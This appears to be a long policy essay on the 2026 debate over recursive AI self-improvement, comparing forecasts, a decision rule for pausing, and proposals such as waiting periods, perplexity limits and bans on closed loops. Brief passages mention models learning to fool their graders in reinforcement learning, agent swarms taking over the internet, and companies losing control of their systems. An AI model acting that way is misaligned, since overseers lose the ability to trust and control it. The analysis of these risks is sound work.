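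They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because another part will become the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

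The two sides disagree about how strong AGI could be developed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expect AI companies to build it in the laboratory, with progress accelerating sharply once AI does all the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace.

None of the five would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and they want independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. All of them think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, whether or not they expect it.

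Events in 2026 have made this agreement somewhat harder to maintain. If METR is right, research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast while people still ran it. It is unclear whether that counts as "dramatic", because the statement sets no numerical threshold.

### What people forecast now

The wording of each forecast matters as much as its date:

| Who and when | What they forecast | Forecast |
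|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median of November 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
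| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, a much lower bar than matching top experts. Kokotajlo gives a 23% chance of passing that higher bar by the end of 2027, according to readers of the August update who quoted his figures from the AI Futures Project's website. Legg's 65% and Kokotajlo's 23% refer to different bars, so the two may expect much the same thing. Kokotajlo and Halstead, who works with him on the forecasts, also assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

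Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are harder to reconcile. Both have stressed what AI lacks and have seen the same results in mathematics. Patel moved his date for superintelligence years earlier because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, while Erdil's median is still fourteen years away.

### What each side says would move it

The largest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is whether strong AGI arrives and spreads within the decade after 2025. They accept that if it does, their framework has failed or is no longer useful. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". But by the time either outcome is clear, the warning would come too late for anyone who had relied on their forecast.

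An earlier test covers 2025–26, which is nearly over. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in that period. Agents improved greatly, but people can still argue about what counts as general and how often an assistant may fail. The joint statement includes no threshold for faster AI research, short of full self-improvement, that would make Narayanan and Kapoor reconsider.

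The *AI 2027* team watches studies of uplift, company revenue, time horizons and harder benchmarks. It has revised its forecasts in both directions in response to this evidence, but has mostly changed the date. In its updates, the team has not named a result that would persuade it that automated research won't lead to an intelligence explosion. Its largest recent change on that subject came from an argument. The team noticed that its forecasting model left out the time a company needs to retrain an AI model with new methods, and its forecast takeoffs became somewhat slower.

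The *AI 2027* team's forecasts imply a test, though the team has set no cut-off. In February, Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. If a company fully automated coding and was still improving its models at an ordinary pace five years later, that would be strong evidence against the fast-feedback view. Partial automation is less informative, because both sides expect it to speed up research only moderately. A reader of the joint statement asked the *AI 2027* team whether the acceleration it expects could start if AI did 60–70% of research tasks while people still supplied the important ideas. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research work in September, so that level of partial automation may arrive well before the full coding automation the test requires.

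## How each judgment bears on the choice of policy

Governments will probably have to choose a policy before anyone has seen what fully automated AI research does. A forecast of its speed is not enough to settle the choice, because people who share a forecast often favor opposite policies.

### Four pairings of forecast and policy

Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view and favour continuing AI development. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that drastic measures designed for a hard-to-control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. Besides their forecast, this position assumes that ordinary law and better defences can contain the harms of a normal technology, and that restricting its development would do more harm than it prevents.

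The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic forecast but still wants restrictions. According to their 2026 reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson agrees that growth and employment look as one would expect with any general-purpose technology, but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons can emerge without even its developers foreseeing them. He therefore supports "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release, but doesn't specify those limits. A company that can't release a model may still develop it, so Thompson is only an approximate example of someone who would slow down a normal technology. Newport is another approximate example, since he calls superintelligence a fairy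 tale but still wants outsiders to stop the companies' reckless experiments.

The AI Futures Project holds the fast-feedback view and supports a pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. To reach this policy, the project also assumes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

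Amodei also expects fast feedback but rejects both premises, or at least gives them less weight. He thinks that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore prefers pacing development to pausing it, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest to combining an expectation of fast feedback with support for a race to be first. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected automated research to compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. The case for racing depends on the premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke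 and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this premise also makes the race extremely dangerous.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule makes the missing premises visible. Let p be the chance that AI research enters a fast, dangerous loop. If it does, a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by k. Let D be the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of pausing, which society pays whether or not the loop is real. The expected benefit of the pause is p × k × D, so the pause is worth its cost when

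*p > C ÷ (k × D)*

Suppose a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25%, so k is 0.05, and set D at 100 and C at 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the pause costs 3 instead, the threshold is 60%. These numbers, and the others in this table, are purely illustrative:

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (k) | Cost of pausing (C) | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 20% |
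| 0.05 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.02 | 3 | 150%, so never |

Tripling the loss from a pause can matter as much as the whole disagreement about speed. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If every such explosion were dangerous, Kokotajlo's estimate would justify a pause with a loss of 1, and Erdil's would be at the threshold. If the loss were 3, even a 50% chance would be too low to justify a pause.

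The two judgments differ most directly over p. They also affect C, sometimes in an unexpected direction. If new methods take decades to spread through the economy, as the normal-technology view holds, a year's delay in the laboratory holds up few benefits in that year, which lowers C. Narayanan and Kapoor still think restrictions have serious drawbacks, mainly because of the powers a government needs to enforce them.

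The value of k depends mostly on separate questions: whether researchers would use the time to make AI safer, whether rivals would stop too, and whether anyone could check. If a pause put less careful developers in the lead, k would be negative and no value of p could justify the pause. D depends partly on ethics, because the loss is far larger if one counts all the people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

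The rule also leaves out dangers that don't depend on a fast self-improvement loop, such as those that worry Thompson. If a pause reduced these dangers by an amount worth B, the threshold would fall to (C − B) ÷ (k × D). With C at 1 and B at 0.5, it falls from 20% to 10%. If B is larger than C, the pause is worthwhile even for someone certain that AI will never improve itself.

### Does anyone know p?

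Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities should not guide public policy at all. They argue this about forecasts of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

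We can't rely on forecasters' records to decide whom to trust about very small risks, because exaggeration of such risks is almost impossible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the more accurate forecaster would have the better score.

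They also object on political grounds. A democratic government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and reasonable people can reject an explanation that rests on a forecaster's guess that the risk is 10%.

These are strong reasons to distrust any precise figure for p, and they apply at least as strongly to k, but a government doesn't need a precise figure. In an exchange published by the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk points out that a probability matters only in relation to a particular decision, and recommends working out the decision threshold first. If the threshold is 20%, it makes no difference whether p is 40% or 70%. Unlike the probability of extinction, part of p can also be measured. METR's assessment is evidence about whether AI research is accelerating, and better data on experiments and computing power could improve estimates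 of whether the acceleration will last. It is much harder to measure whether the resulting systems would be dangerous.

A government that declines to restrict AI is also relying on a judgement about p, even if unstated. So is the warning that drastic measures will do harm if AI is normal, since its importance depends on how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid having to judge p, because most of the measures they recommend would help in either case.

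### The normal-technology advice

They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. In their reply to Thompson, they describe three features that make a restriction extraordinary: it acts on expected harms rather than ones that have occurred, it burdens companies whose tools others might misuse instead of the people who misuse them, and it bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

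Their main practical objection is that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier. The treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because its core techniques are widely known and anyone can get capabilities close to the frontier within months. To maintain the barrier, a government would have to go on to license models, restrict those whose weights anyone can download, and perhaps control where researchers work. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train a model, the barrier would fail, and a society that had neglected its other defences would be badly exposed.

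They draw on earlier attempts to restrict digital technology. In the 1990s the US government controlled the export of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. People defended against computer worms through measures such as paying for reports of flaws and repairing software faster, rather than by restricting access to computers or the internet. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and defenders benefited from free access to them.

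For AI, this approach would mean paying experts to test, with AI's help, the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as those of technology companies. Governments could also guard against engineered diseases by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. They also do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth, since there was a time in the early internet when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They accept that brief restrictions could give defenders time to prepare, and call testing before release a relatively mild measure. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict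 a few companies.

This advice is persuasive for misuse, where society can strengthen the things that attackers would target. It applies less well to a company that loses control of its own systems during a fast loop. Hospitals with better computer security would still be safer then, but nobody knows what defences would work against a system far more capable than the people who designed those defences. The argument that capabilities spread within months is a stronger objection to a pause by one country than to a pause that all the leading countries join, because it implies that a country can't keep AI to itself for long.

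### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

A government can end a pause, but nobody can undo human extinction, so it can make sense to accept the harm a pause does in order to guard against extinction, even if extinction is fairly unlikely. A large D already accounts for how bad extinction would be, but irreversibility also makes the order of decisions matter, because a society that survives can use whatever it learns later.

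The opportunity to learn can also be a reason to delay the pause. Suppose a government waits for clear evidence of a dangerous loop and pauses only then. It pays C only if the loop turns out to be real. Let w be the chance that it recognises the loop in time and can still stop it. The values of the two policies are

*pause now: p × k × D − C*

*wait for evidence: w × p × (k × D − C)*

With p at 30% and the earlier illustrative figures (k = 0.05, D = 100, C = 1), pausing now is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 1.2 if the warning always comes in time, and 0.3 if it comes in time one time in four. Waiting is better if w, the chance that the warning comes in time, is above about 42%.

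The fast-feedback view therefore affects policy through w as well as p. A government has many chances to notice an explosion that takes decades, but if one takes months inside a company that keeps its best models and data private, the warning may come too late or reach only people who have reasons not to stop. The better evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor call for would raise w, so it is valuable even to people who think their forecast is wrong.

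Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, recommends "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026). He means gaining the ability to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He considers the case for having this option quite strong, but is much less sure that countries could make it work. Building the brakes disrupts AI development less than a pause does, because companies can continue until somebody uses them. It also raises w directly.

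Pauses are not perfectly reversible either. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, Matthew Barnett pointed to temporary bans that became permanent and nuclear regulators who became so strict that construction almost ceased for decades. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A pause would also do permanent harm if people died during it of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured.

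### What a delay costs

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies the models of an intelligence explosion, has also studied how much danger would be worth accepting for growth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In one version, people choose how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. According to a summary of a talk by Jones at the Markus Academy (2023), the result is that they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

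The figures follow from growth of 10% a year, a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life worth about six times a person's current annual consumption. Jones assumes in this version that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (economists call this log utility). A year of growth therefore always adds 0.1, while a year of risk takes away 1% of the value of being alive. That value starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year as people get richer. After 40 years it reaches 10, so a year of risk takes away as much as a year of growth adds, and people should stop.

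The result depends mostly on the assumption about how much wellbeing extra wealth adds. If each doubling of consumption instead adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, the same calculation gives a stopping time of about four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. Neither judgment about AI can settle which assumption is right, because the assumptions are about how much people value becoming very rich. The judgments do affect the estimates of growth and risk, but how rich people should become before stopping depends on the ratio between the two. If AI brought a tenth of the growth with a tenth of the risk, the best level of wealth at which to stop would be the same, but it would take ten times as long to reach.

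In this version, the yearly risk never falls, so a temporary pause achieves nothing. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extends the analysis to pauses. Such results can be fragile. The original program had an error that made it miss the best answers, and after a correction in August 2025, it showed that a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the original did not.

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they are then trading years of life for years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make AI risk a subject of serious study, builds a whole argument on this. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million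 in a year of delay. An average person has about 40 more years to live. If superintelligence stopped ageing, Bostrom calculates that this would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it then increases life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

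This comparison is between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom's more useful results are about when to launch. In the basic model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay reduces the 80% chance of success by 2.5% of its value, or two percentage points. Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research will reduce the risk by more than about two points during that year. Rapid safety progress soon makes the risk small enough to launch, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless, so the best delay is longest at rates in between. It is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

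Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of the cases he considers, it is therefore best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Once tests of the system are available, the best policy is to deploy soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed date. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

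Bostrom counts only people alive today, and says that a full assessment would have to include other considerations. In 2003 he argued that, for someone who gives future people equal weight, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Counting future people can therefore lengthen the delay he could defend from a few years to millions of years, without changing any prediction about AI.

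Even for people alive today, the 97% limit is hard to accept. The simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest, and few people would agree to that on humanity's behalf. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says the acceleration that Bostrom mostly favours is abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer.

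Bostrom's argument also affects the decision rule, because the loss from a pause is much larger if superintelligence is really close. Suppose that loss is 1 in any case and another 2 if the loop is real. The threshold for pausing in the earlier example then rises from 20% to 33%. People can consistently cite cures for ageing as a reason against pausing only if they expect AI to produce them soon, and that expectation gives them a stronger reason both to fear the loop and to want what it might produce.

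A long halt may carry other dangers. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but he thought that without AI the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century was above 50%. He concluded that short, well-designed pauses could still be worthwhile, because they might greatly reduce the danger from AI without prolonging the other dangers much. C therefore depends heavily on the length of the pause, and an argument for a six-month pause does not by itself support a sixty-year one.

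### Dangers that need no explosion

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the pause debate focuses too much on whether an intelligence explosion is near. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 20 November 2026) reviews evidence on both sides, including METR's assessment and an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith argues that pacing would help least if progress were sudden, and that AI can be very dangerous without an explosion.

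If AI became godlike almost immediately after passing some threshold, slower progress before the threshold would delay the jump without making it smaller. People would have more time to prepare, but no intermediate system to test their preparations on. In terms of the rule, a very sudden explosion may mean a high p and a low k. The argument is weaker if the self-improvement loop builds up gradually, as it seems to be doing at Anthropic, because people could then slow it down and study it along the way.

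Smith told the podcaster Liron Shapira that an AI short of godlike might be worse. He expects AI to become highly intelligent and autonomous before it has stable goals, and so to resemble a genie before it resembles a god. He considers the genie more dangerous, and expects the worst uses of AI to arrive before the best ones. The July break-in at Hugging Face and December's cryptographic weaknesses show that AI can pose serious risks without an intelligence explosion, though neither came close to catastrophe. Such risks make B larger, but they don't necessarily favour a general pause. A government that fears engineered diseases might get more protection for its money from secure biological laboratories than from a pause.

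The two sides may also disagree more about how fast AI will progress than about how fast it should. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of pacing mostly imagine progress that is fast by historical standards but slower than what many supporters of pacing would accept. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

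A limit that applies only at extreme speeds would do very little harm if the normal-technology view is right, because AI would never reach those speeds. Its downsides would arise mainly if the loop were real, so p drops out of the rule, and the limit is worthwhile whenever k × D is larger than the harm from slowing down. People with very different forecasts could then support the same limit. It would still need a reliable measure of speed and somebody with the power to enforce it, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments tend to expand such powers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody has yet established what pacing would mean in practice.

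### Keeping options open

The RAND research institute responds to the uncertainty with a strategy it calls Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the paper, which recommends that the United States spend money now so that it can still choose between very different policies later. These include leading the world alone, developing superintelligence jointly with China, a verified global halt, and letting markets set the pace. If everything else failed, the country might even build hardened, self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive. RAND identifies five uncertainties that should guide the choice:

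| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain it or protect people from it |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Agreed limits become possible | Only coercion could impose limits |
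| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense if the US can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can a country suppress rivals' AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can continue when others stop |

The dispute over self-improvement bears on how close the danger is and whether a small lead could become decisive, but much less on the other three questions. Someone could be certain that an intelligence explosion was coming and still not know whether to seek a treaty or try to win the race.

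To keep its options open, the United States would invest in safety research, ways to find out what AI systems exist at home and abroad, technology for checking compliance with agreements, and emergency plans. It would also help citizens and companies cope with disruption. Much of this overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. Another RAND paper argues that if AI's risks stay mild, resilience mainly protects profits and competitive positions, but if they become severe, it could determine whether organisations or even countries survive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes concentrating on avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

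Clark, whose company Anthropic develops AI, thinks current American policy amounts to acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

It is hard to keep every option open, because some options undermine others. If a country works to preserve its lead, its rivals have a reason to distrust any offer to stop, but if it slows down to win their trust, it may lose the lead it would need if talks failed. Lifland wants the United States to pause before negotiating, partly because a pause would show China that it is serious. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander, who also fears superintelligence, argues that careful companies should not stop alone. He thinks they should work for a global pause but stay ahead in case it fails, so that they can use the time their lead gives them to work on safety at the last moment. A government may have years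 to try one approach and then the other if AI improves slowly, but it might have time for only one if AI rapidly improves itself.

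## Pausing, pacing and competing: the proposals and what each needs to work

A proposal to slow AI down has to specify when the restriction starts, what it covers and who makes companies obey it. Most of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 are precise about only one or two of these.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want the strictest version. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. A country would then gain nothing by winning the race, so they want the leading powers to end it by treaty. Advanced chips would have to be kept in data centres monitored by international inspectors, and the book suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Publishing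 research on more efficient AI methods would also be illegal, because these let fewer chips do the same work. If a country built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, the others would have to be willing to destroy the data centre.

The treaty would start immediately and have no fixed end. It requires governments to accept nearly all of the book's argument, since a government that thought extinction merely possible would hesitate to threaten a nuclear power with air strikes. Supporters of such a treaty admit that the political will for it does not exist yet and that further AI advances could make it less effective.

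In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, issued a narrower statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Companies could go on making ordinary AI products, which helps to explain the statement's wide appeal, but it doesn't specify how an inspector would recognise work on superintelligence. That omission matters a great deal on the fast-feedback view, because a company might reach superintelligence by having one lawful model do lawful research on the next, though it matters little if superintelligence is a distant prospect.

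### Slowing down on conditions

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Every company could sincerely hold this position and none would ever stop, because each would be waiting for the others. Somebody also has to build a way to verify a slowdown first. A few days later, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that methods for aligning and monitoring AI were still too weak for companies to go on "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted mandatory standards to replace voluntary promises, but Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, thought the plan needed specifics.

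Amodei supplied some of them six days later. He had concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers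 used the time well.

The November sequel turns the plan into an outline for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its terms, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block training as well as release. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and could not train or deploy models whose safety and security lagged behind their capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company which obeys it should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

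Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. It has also delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and over 100 more will follow. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

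How much a waiting period slows the loop depends on how fast the loop already runs. Suppose a company needs either 90 days or, with highly automated research, only 10 days to turn one frontier model into the next, and does nothing useful towards the next model while it waits:

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 models a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
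| 10 days | 36.5 models a year | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 14-day wait takes about 13% off the slower company's pace and 58% off the faster one's. The rule would slow development little if the normal-technology view is right and much more if the fast-feedback view is right, which should make it easier to agree on than a general pause. It would slow both companies less than the table's figures, because they could keep using the previous model during the wait. They might also avoid the wait by introducing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. And as Ord showed, even four generations a year can produce explosive progress if the gain from each is large enough.

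### A limit on how well models predict text

On the day Amodei published his sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

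A limit of this kind needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, and its perplexity shows how badly it does. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/128 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A good predictor can also compress a text into less space, because the tokens it predicts well take fewer bits to store.

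Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one process. If so, perplexity measures a model's strength early, before anyone has trained it for particular tasks or deployed it. Perplexity also reflects better methods, which a limit on computing power doesn't account for. If researchers found ways each year to get the same result from a third of the computing power, a company that obeyed a fixed compute limit could train a model with nine times the effective compute after two years. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing.

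Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it misses much of what makes models capable, because companies teach them to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure doesn't cover. Second, it is easy to game. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where they could keep improving their models without approaching the limit.

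The last drawback is the most serious. The limit might steer companies towards reinforcement learning, the riskier part of training, in which a model learns whatever earns a good mark, and that can include ways of fooling the marker. Gaming looks easier to reduce. Companies would have to measure their models on the same texts, in the same units, and an outside body could keep the texts secret so that nobody trained on them. But nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous, so somebody would have to set the limits by judgement. Pachocki himself wants to combine the measure with others. As Kaplan describes the scheme, each company would adopt the common limits individually and make an unenforced promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone.

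### Forbidding the closed loop

Narayanan would rather regulate the fully closed loop, in which AI builds AI without people, than limit computing power. This fits his broader view, since a compute limit would also restrict products he considers normal and useful. OpenAI has stated that it should not pursue such a loop until doing so is safe, and Kaplan writes that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. So a critic of superintelligence forecasts and two companies that take those forecasts seriously roughly agree on what should be off limits.

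They would find it harder to agree on a definition. If one tired employee approves every step without understanding it, the loop is effectively closed, so a useful rule would have to specify what that employee must be able to understand and refuse. A company might also do most of what people fear without closing the loop. In the future Anthropic considers most likely, for example, 100 people do the work of at least 10,000 while still choosing the direction.

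| Proposal | When it applies | What it restricts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt AI | At once | Advanced chips and AI research everywhere | Governments, by force if necessary |
| Ban on superintelligence | At once, until scientists and the public agree to lift it | Superintelligence only | Not specified |
| Verified pause | When rivals also stop | Frontier development | Not settled |
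| Waiting period | After each major advance | Using a new model to improve the next | Anthropic for now; later the US government |
| Perplexity limits | At each agreed level | Models that predict text too well | The companies themselves, at first |
| Rule on closed loops | When people no longer take part | AI building AI | A regulator |

### The case for continued competition

A slowdown delays whatever good AI would have done. Amodei gives an example that weakens the case for his own proposal. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI research speeds up medicine at all, any pause will make some patients miss a cure they would otherwise have received. If the normal-technology view is right, this harm is smaller but doesn't disappear, because clinical trials and adoption take years whenever they start, so delaying their start also delays their completion.

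Competition also spreads power. In the same essay that proposes limits, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A pause that stopped every company from advancing would leave a few firms in control of the best models and prevent newcomers from challenging them. Whichever government or committee ran the pause would also have the power to decide who may resume.

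Another obstacle to a pause is that rivals would carry on. *Governance of superintelligence*, written in 2023 by OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year and more groups were trying. A careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones and loses influence over them. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for a company in the lead. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect exists, but thinks that the standards at this "top" are still woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence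 by leading it.

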